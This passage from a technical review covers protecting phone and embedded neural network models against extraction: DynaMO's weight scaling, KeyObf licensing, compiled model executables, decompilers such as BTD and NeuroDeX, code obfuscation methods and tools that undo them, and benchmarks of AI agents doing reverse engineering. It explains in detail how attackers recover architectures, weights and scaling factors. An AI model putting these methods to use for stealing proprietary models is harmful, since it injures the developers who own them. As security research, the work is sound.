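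If an operator's output goes to several places, each place needs a correction. Step 3 of the small network feeds both step 4 and the addition in step 5. DynaMO can correct the scaling in step 4's filters, but the addition has no weights to change. DynaMO could put an injected operator on that path to divide by *a*. Alternatively, as Song and colleagues suggest, a developer can scale everything that enters the addition by the same factor and correct the result later.

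The correct output therefore depends on DynaMO's injected operators. ModelObfuscator's injected operators had no effect on the output, which is how DLModelExplorer found them. If an attacker replaces one of DynaMO's correcting operators with a copy step, the factor of *a* remains and the output changes, so the operator appears to be part of the original model.

### Getting past a clipped activation

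The rule above works only for linear layers, but most convolutions in neural networks on phones are followed by an activation function, a fixed nonlinear step. A common one, ReLU6, turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 6 into 6. TensorFlow Lite merges the convolution and activation into a single operator, so DynaMO can't insert a correction between them. Instead, it adds an operator after the merged one to divide the scaled output by *a* and apply the same limits again.

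Suppose the original convolution produces 9, which ReLU6 reduces to 6. The table follows this value through DynaMO's version with two choices of *a*.

| Stage | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled output of the convolution | 4.5 | 18 |
| After the first ReLU6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| After dividing by *a* | 9 | 3 |
| After the second ReLU6 | 6 | 3 |

The first result is correct and the second is wrong. With *a* = 2, the first ReLU6 cuts 18 down to 6, and dividing by 2 then gives 3 instead of 6. A value of 4, which needs no clipping in the original network, would also end up as 3. With *a* between 0 and 1, the first ReLU6 only cuts values that were above 6 in the original, and the second one lowers these to 6. For example, with *a* = 0.5, an original value of 20 becomes 10, then 6, then 12 and finally 6. DynaMO therefore always chooses *a* between 0 and 1.

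To protect a whole network, DynaMO first applies ModelObfuscator's changes. It then tries to pair operators at random, making as many attempts as the network has operators, and chooses a new *a* for each pair. Some operators may be scaled several times and others not at all. Zhou and colleagues argue that leaving some unscaled is acceptable because an attacker can't tell which weights are genuine.

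### How DynaMO performed

The researchers ran DLModelExplorer again on the same ten models, this time with DynaMO and 30 injected operators.

| Average over ten models | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|
| Weight arrays extracted | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Operators correctly sorted into real and injected | 99.89% | 60.04% |
| Operator types correctly named | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| Structure similarity | 0.98 | 0.58 |

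Protection varied widely between models. The tool extracted 25 percent of the weight arrays from LeNet but 69 percent from EfficientNet. Song and colleagues measured a similar average, 51.6 percent, on their own six networks.

The tool recognised only 0.5 percent of the injected operators. It sorted about 60 percent of all operators correctly because it labelled almost everything as real, and about 60 percent of the operators were real.

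DynaMO's outputs differ slightly from the original model's because scaling introduces rounding errors. The largest error averaged about one part in seven million of the largest output value, which is too small to matter in practice.

Zhou and colleagues also measured speed on a phone, which they had not done for ModelObfuscator in 2023. On a Xiaomi 11 Pro, the average time for 1,000 inputs rose about 1 percent, from 73.9 to 74.8 seconds. On a workstation, it rose 4 percent. These tests used 20 injected operators, so the version that resisted the attack, which had 30, may be slightly slower.

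Average memory use rose by 28.1 percent, from 58.4 to 74.8 megabytes. Most of the increase comes from the changes DynaMO shares with ModelObfuscator, which used 72.8 megabytes on its own.

Song and colleagues found a much larger slowdown. Their average inference time rose from 209 milliseconds to 335 with ModelObfuscator and 388 with DynaMO, an 86 percent increase for DynaMO. One likely reason is that their networks classify very small images, so each layer runs quickly and each added operator lengthens the total time by a larger proportion. The original DynaMO results show a similar pattern, since LeNet, the smallest network, took 38 percent longer on the workstation.

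### What DynaMO hides of the architecture

DynaMO protects weights better than it protects the architecture. Multiplying an array by *a* doesn't change its shape. Step 3's scaled filters still form a 32 × 3 × 3 × 16 array, which reveals the layer.

This suggests that DLModelExplorer could still name most of the real operators, even though its overall score fell to 57.6 percent. Zhou and colleagues do not report a separate score for real operators, but their figures for individual models give some indication. The naming score covers every operator the tool classifies as real, which under DynaMO includes nearly all the injected ones. If the tool named all the real operators correctly and none of the injected ones, its naming score would be about the same as its sorting score. The two scores are identical for three of the ten models and within four percentage points for another four. In the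 fruit model, for example, both are 52.54 percent. PoseNet is the clearest exception, at 26 percent for naming and 58 percent for sorting.

So DynaMO seems mainly to hide which operators are real, and a different test might reveal that too. Zhou and colleagues describe an injected operator as a linear operator whose weights are an identity matrix multiplied by a factor, so its output is the same multiple of its input everywhere, except where values are clipped. A trained convolution is very unlikely to behave like this. An attacker could probably find the injected operators by this pattern, merge their factors into neighbouring layers and delete them. This is an inference from the design, and neither team reports trying it.

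The extraction rate of 52.52 percent also makes the weights look safer than they are. If DynaMO halves every number in an array, the extraction counts as a failure, even though the attacker is missing only the scaling factor. The numbers keep their proportions, so each filter still points in the same direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues exploit this property in *Game of Arrows* to attack related protections for language models.

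An attacker may not need the missing factor, because the scaled weights and injected operators together form a working network with the same outputs as the original. A competitor who recorded all of it, including the connections, could rebuild it in PyTorch, calculate gradients and retrain it for another task. *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about obfuscation methods that split operators or insert pairs that cancel out, since the attacker still recovers an equivalent, though more complicated, network. The paper does not test DynaMO, but DynaMO's scaled pairs fit the description.

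Huang and colleagues point out that the hidden parts of an obfuscated phone model must still combine into the original function, and this limit also applies to DynaMO. ModelObfuscator reassembles the true weights inside each operator. DynaMO spreads that work over two or more operators, so recording one operator at a time may not reveal the true weights, but recording the whole chain still captures the function.

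The evidence for DynaMO's resilience comes from Song and colleagues, who tested it with the 2024 tool built to defeat ModelObfuscator. Huang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists no attack designed for DynaMO, so how it would fare against an attacker who knows how it works is still an open question.

### Keeping part of the correction outside the app

Song and colleagues use DynaMO's scaling to control who can run a network, which neither ModelObfuscator nor DynaMO does. Their scheme, KeyObf, splits each correction 1/*a* into two factors. If *a* is 0.2, the correction is 5, which could be split into 0.25 and 20. The app contains the 0.25, and an encrypted licence file supplies the 20. Without a valid licence, the library does not run the network, and an attacker who bypasses this check gets wrong outputs.

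The researchers also tried to find the missing factors by trial and error. They assumed an attacker who has 100 labelled pictures, knows the range of possible factors and can test different values in the network. With ten factors, an automatic search restored at least 90 percent of the original accuracy in all three trials, using up to 2,000 guesses each. The guesses did not have to be exact, because in the arrangement used for these trials, the network stayed above that level even with every factor 3 percent too high.

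More factors made the search harder. It succeeded in one of three trials with 22 factors and in none with 44 or more. KeyObf can use a separate factor for every channel, which meant 352 factors in the network tested.

Using more factors does not protect against a paying customer who watches the program run. The library decrypts the licence and multiplies by the factors on the customer's device, so the factors have to appear in its memory. A competitor could buy a licence and record them. Song and colleagues assume that customers examine only the files they receive, and leave the protection of factors during use to future work.

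## Replacing the model file with compiled code, and decompiling that code

ModelObfuscator and DynaMO both leave a model file in the app, so an attacker knows where to start. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) proposed shipping the app without one. Their tool, CustomDLCoder, converts a TensorFlow Lite network into a C++ program, which the developer then compiles. The layers become functions, and the weights become data inside the program. The result is a model executable, a network in machine code with no separate model file. Specialised compilers already produced model executables, and by 2022 researchers had tools that could turn these executables back into networks.

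### How CustomDLCoder builds the program

An inference library has to be ready for any network. TensorFlow Lite contains several versions of each operator, for different processors and types of number, and picks one while the app runs. CustomDLCoder makes these choices in advance and copies only the code that one network needs. It works in four steps:

1. Model parsing reads the layers from the model file and finds the library's source code for each one, as ModelObfuscator does.
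2. Computing unit extraction keeps the version of that code that suits the target device and the network's type of number, and drops the rest.
3. Configuration analysis creates the data that the code needs, such as the weight arrays and the stride.
4. Dynamic configuration fills in settings that the model file lacks, because the library normally works them out from the state of the device or the data. The tool tries combinations until the program's outputs match the original network's on 100 random inputs.

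A large network has too many combinations to try them all, so the tool assumes that operators with the same name and known settings also share the same unknown settings. Steps 3 and 4 of the small network are both 3 × 3 convolutions with the same stride, so the tool would look for one set of values that works for both.

### What the conversion saves

The researchers tested CustomDLCoder on eleven models, including GPT-2, a language model, and the fruit and skin-cancer models from their earlier work. The outputs were identical to those of TensorFlow Lite.

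| Average over 11 models | TensorFlow Lite | CustomDLCoder | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per input, workstation (x86-64) | 167.7 ms | 131.2 ms | 21.8% |
| Time per input, phone (ARM64) | 117.4 ms | 88.9 ms | 24.3% |
| Peak memory, workstation | 87.3 MB | 27.2 MB | 68.8% |
| Peak memory, phone | 85.9 MB | 55.0 MB | 36.0% |
| Storage, phone | 94.0 MB | 52.2 MB | 44.5% |

The program is faster because it no longer has to read a model file and set up each operator. Two large networks, GPT-2 and the depth estimator MiDaS, account for more than three quarters of the time saved on the workstation. The median saving is smaller, about 14 percent on the workstation and 15 percent on the phone, and PoseNet became 3 percent slower on the phone.

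The memory saving measured on the workstation may be overstated. GPT-2's program takes up 309 megabytes of storage, most of it presumably weights, yet its measured memory use there was only 95 megabytes. The researchers used Massif, which by default counts only the memory a program requests while it runs, so it may have missed weights built into the program. On the phone, GPT-2 used 323 megabytes. The phone's average saving of 36 percent is therefore probably the better guide, and it still compares well with DynaMO, which increases memory use.

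### What the security tests left out

Zhou and colleagues tested CustomDLCoder against the attacks they had used on ModelObfuscator, which were format converters, file parsers and Smart App Attack. They also added a keyword search for signs of a model inside an app package. None of the attacks worked on CustomDLCoder. ModelObfuscator stopped all of them except the keyword search, which found all eleven obfuscated models.

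This is weak evidence, because all of these attacks look for a model file or a recognisable description of the network, and CustomDLCoder removes both. The researchers did not try to decompile the program, trace it while it ran, or test side channels, and they note that it uses the processor in the same way as the original network. As with ModelObfuscator, they recommend adding ordinary code obfuscation but did not test it.

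CustomDLCoder's program may be fairly easy to analyse, because its calculations come from TensorFlow Lite's public source code. An attacker could compile the same source and look for matching functions. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) exploited a similar weakness in programs from NNFusion, a Microsoft compiler. These programs call a known mathematics library, so an attacker can identify each operator from the library function called, and find the layer's sizes and the location of its weights in the data passed to that function. CustomDLCoder's design suggests that its programs have much the same structure, although a C++ compiler might merge some of the functions and make them harder to recognise.

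### How compilers blur the layers

TVM and Glow, two widely used deep learning compilers, generate new code for each network instead of copying it from a library. The chipmaker NXP includes a version of Glow in its development kit for low-power microcontrollers.

An inference library has one general convolution function, which receives the sizes at run time. A compiler such as TVM can instead build the sizes into the code. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *DnD* that two convolutions of different sizes then become two different functions. In the small network, step 3 has 16 input channels and step 4 has 32, so each would get its own function.

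The compiler also optimises the network, which makes the layers harder to tell apart. Operator fusion, for example, combines neighbouring operators into one function. The compiler could merge step 4 of the small network with the addition in step 5. The program would then add the shortcut value to each result immediately after calculating it, leaving no boundary between the two steps in the machine code. When Liu and colleagues compiled the image network ResNet18 with TVM, full optimisation reduced the average number of functions, including helper functions, from 281 to 204. Glow produced only 39 functions for the network's 69 operators.

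Loop tiling splits a long loop into blocks that suit the processor. Step 3 has 32 output channels, which the program might handle eight at a time. One loop would run four times and another eight times, so 32 would no longer appear as a loop bound. The compiler may also rearrange the weights to match, turning an array of 32 × 16 × 3 × 3 numbers into one of 4 × 16 × 3 × 3 × 8. It can unroll a short loop by writing out every repetition, which removes the loop bound.

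An ordinary decompiler turns machine code into something like C code. Given a model executable, it produces long stretches of arithmetic that reveal little about the network's layers.

### From machine code back to layers

Optimisation changes the code, but a convolution still multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Neural network decompilers look for this arithmetic. They first use an ordinary disassembler to divide the program into functions, then identify which operators each function implements.

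BTD, the decompiler that Liu and colleagues built, uses a learned classifier for this. They compiled 15 public image networks and trained the classifier on each function's instruction sequence.

DnD instead uses symbolic execution, which runs code with symbols in place of numbers to produce a formula. It runs only one iteration of each loop, because every iteration does the same calculation on different data. It then compares the formula with templates made by compiling known operators. The formula is much the same on every type of processor, so one set of templates works for several types.

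Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, give the decompiled code to a language model and ask it to choose from a list of operators. For TVM programs, their tool first shortens the list by checking the sizes of the arrays. For example, a function that takes a 1 × 1000 × 1 × 1 array and produces a 1 × 1000 array can only be flattening the array.

To rebuild the computational graph, BTD and NeuroDeX run the program and record the memory addresses that each function uses. Two functions are connected if one writes its output where the other reads its input. One run on a meaningless image of the right size is enough to find these connections, because every input passes through every layer. The tools can also copy the weights from memory during the same kind of run, but they need each layer's sizes to arrange the weights correctly.

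### Recovering the sizes of one convolution

Without optimisation, step 3 of the small network might compile into these loops:

```
for each of 32 output channels
  for each of 16 rows
    for each of 16 columns
      total = constant for this output channel
      for each of 16 input channels
        for each of 3 filter rows
          for each of 3 filter columns
            total = total + input value × weight
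      store total
```

The machine code has no such labels, only loops and memory addresses. NeuroDeX's method for Glow programs starts with the kernel size, the height and width of the filters. It looks for consecutive loops with the same bound, and the two innermost loops here each run three times, so the kernel is 3 × 3. The function reads 32 constants, one per output channel, so there are 32 output channels. It also reads 4,608 weights, which gives the number of input channels:

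4,608 / (32 × 3 × 3) = 16

If the compiler has unrolled the inner loops, their bounds are gone, but BTD can get the same answer from memory addresses. Symbolic execution gives a formula for one output value, which here is a sum of 144 products plus the constant. Each number takes up four bytes. Within one input channel, the formula uses numbers at these distances from the first:

0, 4, 8, 72, 76, 80, 144, 148, 152

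The numbers come in runs of three, so the kernel is three wide. A 3 × 3 kernel uses nine numbers per channel, so 144 numbers cover 16 input channels. Rows start 72 bytes apart, so each row holds 18 numbers. Step 2 produces rows of only 16, so the program must have added one zero at each end. Dividing the 4,608 weights by 144 gives 32 output channels.

The stride comes from the same output-height formula that DLModelExplorer uses. With 16 input rows, two rows of padding and 16 output rows, the only whole-number stride that fits is 1.

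Loop tiling doesn't change the number of weights, so these calculations still work. The decompiler still has to put the rearranged weights back in order, which BTD did for 33 of the 34 convolutions that TVM had rearranged in this way. Another error came from a different optimisation, in which TVM sometimes reshapes the input before a convolution, so the gaps between addresses no longer reflect the kernel. BTD checks that every size is a whole number and, if one is not, works out the sizes from the neighbouring layers instead.

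Functions in TVM programs check the sizes of the arrays they receive, so NeuroDeX can read the sizes directly from those checks. One function in Li and colleagues' paper expects an array of 1 × 28 × 28 × 28 × 4 numbers. The compiler had split the channels into 28 blocks of four, so the layer has 112 channels.

### How well the decompilers work

The table compares three decompilers that recover both architecture and weights.

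| | DnD | BTD | NeuroDeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | TVM, Glow | TVM, Glow, NNFusion | TVM, Glow |
| Optimisation | Disputed | None and full | None and full |
| Processors | x86-64 and two ARM instruction sets | x86-64 | x86-64 and ARM64 |
| Tests | Three networks | 65 executables | 96 executables |
| Rebuilt network | Same classifications as the original | Correct for 59 executables | Matches 88 originals after corrections; approximates 8 with integer weights |

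DnD's entry for optimisation is "disputed" because Li and colleagues say the tool cannot analyse optimised executables, yet it worked on programs compiled by Glow, which optimises fully by default. They rate another tool, LibSteal, lower, saying that it can't decompile standalone executables or handle optimised code, and that the models it recovers are not very accurate.

All six of BTD's failures were on versions of ResNet18. Its built-in checks could repair three of them. In the other three, it put about 73,000 weights of one convolution in the wrong order, and the researchers needed the original model to correct the order.

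Liu and colleagues tested the rebuilt networks by recompiling them and comparing their outputs with those of the original executables. For image classifiers, they used 100 pictures and required the same labels and nearly the same confidence scores. The rebuilt networks also run in PyTorch, so a competitor could retrain them for another task. The researchers used the rebuilt networks' gradients to find 151 times as many adversarial examples in 20 minutes as they could by only querying the executable. DnD has also recovered a network from a program used on a real microcontroller.

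BTD's reliability at identifying operators is less certain. Liu and colleagues reported accuracy close to 100 percent, but Li and colleagues found that 57.9 percent of the TVM training data and 18.3 percent of the Glow data also appeared in the test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, its average accuracy ranged from 55 to 80 percent, depending on the compiler and its version. On one optimised version of MobileNet, accuracy fell to 3 percent.

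Liu and colleagues kept the test networks out of the training data, so the overlap probably consists of functions that different networks share. An attacker whose target uses common layers would have the same advantage. The lower figures are a better guide to how well BTD would work on unusual layers. After Li and colleagues corrected the misidentified operators, BTD recovered every network in their comparison.

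NeuroDeX correctly identified 99.2 percent of operators in TVM programs and 97.6 percent in Glow programs, though it still needed some corrections by hand. In one case, the language model inferred a kernel size of 17 instead of 13 from a multiplication by 1/169. The main tests used GPT-4o, but the smaller GPT-4o mini identified only about a third of the operators in Glow programs.

Decompilation is fast enough to be practical. In a comparison on four networks, NeuroDeX took between 41 seconds and about five minutes to identify the operators and their settings, while BTD took between 93 seconds and 72 minutes.

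### Integer weights and unreadable formats

Networks that store their weights as small integers are harder to recover. TVM can give each layer its own scale, and the optimised code combines these scales with other multiplications. NeuroDeX then recovers each layer's weights multiplied by an unknown factor, much like an attacker who has recorded scaled weights from DynaMO.

To find the factors, Li and colleagues ran 5,000 pictures through the executable and trained the rebuilt network to match the executable's answers. They kept the recovered weights fixed and trained only the missing factors. The four networks rebuilt this way gave the same top answer as the original for at least 73 percent of test pictures. Agreement varied more when TVM used one scale for the whole network, falling as low as 26.4 percent. Average agreement over both methods was 72 percent.

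For comparison, the researchers trained the same architectures from random weights on the same 5,000 pictures. These networks agreed with the originals at most 0.6 percent of the time, so knowing the architecture was of little use here without the weights or much more data. The success with the missing factors suggests that an attacker might learn DynaMO's factors in a similar way, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

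Instead of a model executable, some devices use an inference library with a model file in a proprietary format. BTD and DnD can't analyse these because the code doesn't reflect the network's layers. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studies data instead of code. It records the numbers that enter and leave each operator while the network runs. A model trained on artificial examples then infers the operator's type and settings from those numbers. This is possible because a convolution, for example, transforms its input in a characteristic way whatever code performs it.

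Special chips for neural networks make recovery harder because they hide the data passing between layers. Wu and colleagues got around this by preventing the software from using the chip, so it ran the layers on the main processor instead. NeuroScope recovers only the architecture, not the weights. It worked on five networks across three devices, including two networks that process sequences, so a secret file format does not necessarily keep the architecture secret.

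### The assumption of ordinary code

DnD, BTD and NeuroDeX were designed for code that comes straight from a standard compiler. Wu and colleagues state that DnD assumes no obfuscation, and Liu and colleagues leave obfuscated executables to future work. Liu and colleagues expect that disguising the code would make operators harder to identify, and that disguising the data would interfere with recovering sizes from memory. Li and colleagues say that obfuscation could stop NeuroDeX from identifying operators and their settings, because its methods for both rely on readable decompiled code. They also warn that obfuscation might make the network slower or less accurate. As of 2025, the compilers had no built-in obfuscation, and there was no standard way to add it.

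## Code obfuscation of the inference program

ModelObfuscator and CustomDLCoder both rely on ordinary code obfuscation for the last layer of protection. In the ModelObfuscator paper, Zhou and colleagues call it a mature technology that makes code "unreadable and unable to be reverse engineered", but they also write that traditional code obfuscation has trouble protecting a model's structure and parameters. Song and colleagues also recommend code obfuscation for the inference library in their 2026 licensing scheme.

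### A convolution loop, obfuscated five ways

In step 3 of the small network, each output value is the sum of 144 products and a constant. Suppose the program has copied the 144 inputs for one output value into a list called `patch`. This loop then calculates the value for output channel `k`:

```
total = bias[k];
for (i = 0; i < 144; i++)
    total = total + patch[i] * weight[k][i];
output[k] = total;
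```

Step 3 has 8,192 output values, so the line inside the loop runs about 1.2 million times per picture. The whole network needs about 4 million such multiplications, and many real networks need far more. If an obfuscator adds anything to that line, the processor has to execute the addition every time the line runs.

Identifier stripping deletes names or replaces them with meaningless ones:

```
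a = a + c[i] * d[k][i];
```

Compiling usually discards variable names anyway, so stripping mainly removes function names. It adds no runtime overhead. Stripping would hinder DLModelExplorer, which relies on names, but it does not change the arithmetic.

Control-flow flattening cuts the code into blocks and puts them under a dispatcher, which uses a number to choose the next block:

```
state = 1;
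while (state != 0)
    switch (state) {
        case 1: total = bias[k]; i = 0; state = 2; break;
        case 2: state = (i < 144) ? 3 : 4; break;
        case 3: total = total + patch[i] * weight[k][i];
                i++; state = 2; break;
        case 4: output[k] = total; state = 0; break;
    }
```

The blocks can now appear in any order, and a real obfuscator would use large random numbers for the states. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) describes a stronger version that first splits the blocks into smaller pieces. Even in the simple version shown here, the program passes through the dispatcher twice for every multiplication, or about 2.4 million times in step 3. Fast inference programs also depend on instructions that multiply several pairs of numbers at once, and flattening can prevent the compiler from using them.

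An opaque predicate is a condition whose result the developer knows in advance but a reader has to work out:

```
if ((n * (n + 1)) % 2 == 0)
    total = total + patch[i] * weight[k][i];
else
    total = total - patch[i] * weight[k][0];
```

For any whole number `n`, either `n` or `n + 1` is even, so their product is even and the second calculation never runs. Adding such dead branches is usually called bogus control flow. Here, the condition requires an extra addition, multiplication and test on every pass through the loop. The developer could avoid nearly all of this extra work by putting the condition outside the loop, but the loop itself would then stay readable.

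A mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) expression replaces simple arithmetic with an equivalent mixture of arithmetic and operations on individual bits. One such identity for whole numbers is

*x* + *y* = (*x* ∨ *y*) + (*x* ∧ *y*)

The operation ∨ (OR) gives a 1 wherever either number has a 1, and ∧ (AND) gives a 1 only where both do. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so OR gives 111, which is 7, and AND gives 001, which is 1. Their sum is 8, as it should be. In a network that calculates with whole numbers, the line in the loop could become:

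```
p = patch[i] * weight[k][i];
total = (total | p) + (total & p);
```

Three operations replace one addition, and obfuscators usually nest many such identities to produce much longer expressions.

Virtualisation translates the code into instructions for an invented processor and adds an interpreter that carries them out. The line in the loop might become:

```
LOAD patch
LOAD weight
MULTIPLY
ADD
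NEXT
REPEAT
```

The program stores these instructions as numbers. The interpreter reads each number, looks up its meaning and runs a short piece of code called a handler. A disassembler shows the interpreter but not the loop. According to *OASIF* (2026), a paper on language models that read machine code, the commercial tools Themida and Code Virtualizer use 138 virtual instructions, each matching one ordinary instruction. VMProtect has 237 and sometimes uses several for one ordinary instruction. A single multiplication may take dozens of ordinary instructions because every virtual instruction needs its own lookup and jump.

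### Why the loop and the weights still show

An attacker can work out the architecture without readable code. For step 3, they only need to learn that it has 32 output channels and uses 144 weights for each. The five changes don't alter how many times the real multiplication runs, and by themselves they don't move the weights in memory. So a record of memory accesses would still show the program reading the same 32 groups of 144 weights for each position in the picture.

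Code obfuscation has more to hide in ordinary software than in a neural network, because much of ordinary software's value lies in its decisions about what to do next. A neural network makes few decisions and consists mostly of fixed loops. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* that control-flow flattening and opaque predicates are less effective on networks for this reason.

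The weights are easy to spot because they form large blocks of similar data, such as the 18,432 bytes of filters in step 3. Most trained weights are between −1 and 1, so in the common 32-bit format every fourth byte has one of only a few values. A simple statistical scan could find such a block in a program file. Encrypting the weights has the same weakness as encrypting a model file, unless the program decrypts each weight only when needed, which adds work to every multiplication.

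### Tests on compiled networks

There is little direct evidence of how well code obfuscation protects a neural network. No published test seems to have applied it to ModelObfuscator's library or CustomDLCoder's programs. The existing tests use model executables from deep learning compilers.

Hu and colleagues built FLOB, a tool that applies MBA expressions to floating-point numbers, the format most networks calculate in. The identities above fail on this format because it stores a number's sign, scale and digits in separate groups of bits. FLOB therefore scales the numbers up to integers, does the obfuscated calculation and scales the result back. To apply exclusive OR to 3.75 and 1.5, for example, it multiplies both by 4 to get 15 and 6, applies exclusive OR to get 9, and divides by 4 to get 2.25. In practice it gives every number 2,240 binary digits, enough to avoid additional rounding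 error. It also breaks each multiplication into shifts and additions.

FLOB creates its own identities by generating random terms and searching for coefficients that make their sum equal the original calculation. For one addition in a convolution, Hu and colleagues show the terms ((*r* ∧ *x*) ⊕ *y*) ∨ *x* and ¬(*y* ⊕ *x*) ∧ *y*, each with a coefficient of 1, where *r* is an extra variable, ⊕ is exclusive OR and ¬ reverses every bit. The terms simplify to *x* ∨ *y* and *x* ∧ *y*, so this is equivalent to the identity above, and *r* has no effect. FLOB needs to check only the eight combinations of single-bit values, because a linear identity of this kind that holds for single bits holds for numbers of any length.

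FLOB seemed to protect programs well against BTD, the neural network decompiler. BTD reconstructed every function in the unprotected programs but only 4.5 percent of functions after FLOB was applied. It reconstructed about 37 percent after NeuroShield, a compiler that disguises networks by merging and rearranging their operators. The obfuscated programs produced the same outputs as the originals in every test but ran much slower. The figures for Tigress and Loki, two general-purpose obfuscators, come from earlier tests that Hu and colleagues cite.

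| Obfuscator | Networks | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| FLOB, a tenth of floating-point operations | Seven | 2 to 62 times, about 40 on average |
| FLOB, all floating-point operations | Seven | 10 to 133 times, about 62 on average |
| Tigress | MNIST, ResNet, MobileNet | 194 to 258 times |
| Loki | MNIST | Up to 1,700 times |

With full protection, the image classifier MobileNetV2 would take more than two seconds per picture on a fast workstation, up from 23 milliseconds. That might be tolerable for scanning a single document, but not for live video. Protecting only a tenth of the operations reduces the average slowdown by about a third, probably because the tenth is a share of the operations in the code, and some of the protected ones are in the loops that run most often.

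The low recovery rate is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because BTD identifies operators with a classifier trained on ordinary compiled code and was likely to fail on code that looks completely different. Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who had adapted to FLOB. In their example, the program converts two ordinary floating-point numbers to obfuscated form, adds them in that form and immediately converts the result back. A probe at these conversions could record both inputs and the result, and a few records would be enough to recognise an addition without analysing the obfuscated code in between.

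### How tools simplify obfuscated code

Dynamic instrumentation works well against dead branches and flattening. An attacker records which blocks run and in what order, then deletes the ones that never run. Deleting them is risky in ordinary software, where an unused block may still run on an unusual input. In a convolution, nearly all the real code runs for every picture, so a block that stays unused is probably fake. The attacker can also use the recorded order to see how the flattened blocks connect.

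A symbolic execution tool can do some of this without running the program normally. For the opaque predicate, it uses a solver to show that *n*(*n* + 1) can never be odd, then removes the second branch. In the flattened loop, it can work out the value of `state` at the end of each block and connect the block directly to its successor. The result is again the plain sum of products that neural network decompilers look for.

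Program synthesis runs a piece of code on sample inputs and searches for a short expression that gives the same outputs, regardless of how the code is written. If inputs of 5 and 3 give 8, and 2 and 7 give 9, the tool might try *x* + *y* and test it on more samples. Making the MBA expression longer does little to stop this, because it still computes the same simple function.

Other tools simplify MBA expressions with algebra. One of them, MBA-Blast, uses the same fact about single bits that FLOB uses to build its expressions. It tests an expression on single bits to get a small table of results, from which it can construct a simpler expression with the same table.

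Hu and colleagues obfuscated 200 expressions from real networks with FLOB, then ran three tools on them. The table gives the results for FLOB's mildest setting.

| Tool | Method | Success rate in its own paper | Success rate against FLOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMBA | Algebra | 99.7% | 64.7% |
| PROMBA | Algebra and synthesis | 84.4% | 57.1% |
| XSMIR | Synthesis from inputs and outputs | 76.3% | 36.2% |

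Stronger obfuscation settings further reduced the success of GAMBA and PROMBA but made less difference to XSMIR, which uses only inputs and outputs. XSMIR had 60 seconds per expression, while the other two had an hour or more. All three tools were designed for integers, so versions built for floating-point numbers might do better. Even a success rate of one in three could be useful to an attacker, because a network repeats the same few calculations and an attacker can use a solved expression to help work out what its neighbours do.

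Virtualisation adds a step for attackers, who first have to find the interpreter's dispatcher and handlers, then work out what each handler does. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) presents a small language model that labels these parts with 99.8 percent accuracy. VMPredator, described in *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026), automates the analysis of programs protected by VMProtect and outperformed the other publicly available tools its makers tried. Labelling the handlers removes some of the tedious work but does not recover the original program.

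### Language models and the cost of manual work

Zhou and colleagues argued in 2023 that reverse engineering ModelObfuscator's library would take considerable manual effort. Hu and colleagues made a similar argument for MBA expressions in 2026, citing the "substantial computational and manual effort" needed to simplify them. Language models weaken this argument, though the evidence on obfuscated code is mixed.

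Early results favoured the defender. *LLM4Decompile* (2024) introduced language models trained to turn machine code back into C, and found that either flattening or bogus control flow was enough to defeat them. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) cites a finding that each method cut the decompilation success rate by more than 70 percent, and predicts that AI agents will fail on most obfuscated programs.

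*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested language models on programs obfuscated with up to six methods at once. With all six applied, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 63 percent for preserving the program's meaning, ahead of two models specialised for such work. This score is hard to interpret because it measures similarity, not whether the recovered code works. Code with bogus control flow scored 71 percent before deobfuscation and 69 percent after DeepSeek-R1 cleaned it up. The model did reduce a standard estimate of the effort needed to read the code by 63 percent. The general-purpose models tested, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, were already old when the paper appeared.

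Newer models working as agents, with disassemblers and other tools, have done better on small programs. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave agents twelve programs of 17 to 54 lines and asked them to find an input that each program would accept. Agents had five minutes and three attempts per program. GPT-5.5 solved eleven, Claude Opus 4.7 seven and Kimi K2 five. One program used opaque predicates, and another, which GPT-5.5 solved, contained a tiny virtual machine. On eight puzzles taken from public collections, GPT-5.5 solved only three.

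Agents can also match skilled people on some tasks. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) compared nine models with human analysts on two programs, scoring their understanding of each out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, while the ten best of 48 human analysts averaged 6.7 and 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 also matched the human group. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 and 47 minutes. The test was not about obfuscation, and the agents could read the code but not run it, so they had no access to instrumentation.

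Models fall further short on harder tasks. On the 432 cryptographic programs in *CREBench* (2026), the best model scored 64 out of 100, compared with 92 for human experts, and recovered the hidden answer in 59 percent of cases. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On the hard ones, agents usually mapped the program's structure but failed to understand its logic, and giving them more time or money rarely helped.

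A neural network may be easier for an agent than these puzzles because the agent only has to recognise standard operators, as NeuroDeX's language model already does in unobfuscated code. Length could be a bigger problem, because obfuscation makes programs much longer. Doria and colleagues examined 4,000 real programs and found that between 2 and 39 percent, depending on the type, were too long for a one-million-token context window even after decompilation. An agent can work through a long program in parts, but then it has to keep track of what it has found.

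No one seems to have published a test of an agent on an obfuscated model executable or inference library, so nobody knows how long obfuscation would delay one. But a developer can no longer assume that a competitor needs weeks of a skilled analyst's time. Newer AI models have replaced the ones tested so far, and an agent that can run the program could also use instrumentation.

### What obfuscation can promise in theory

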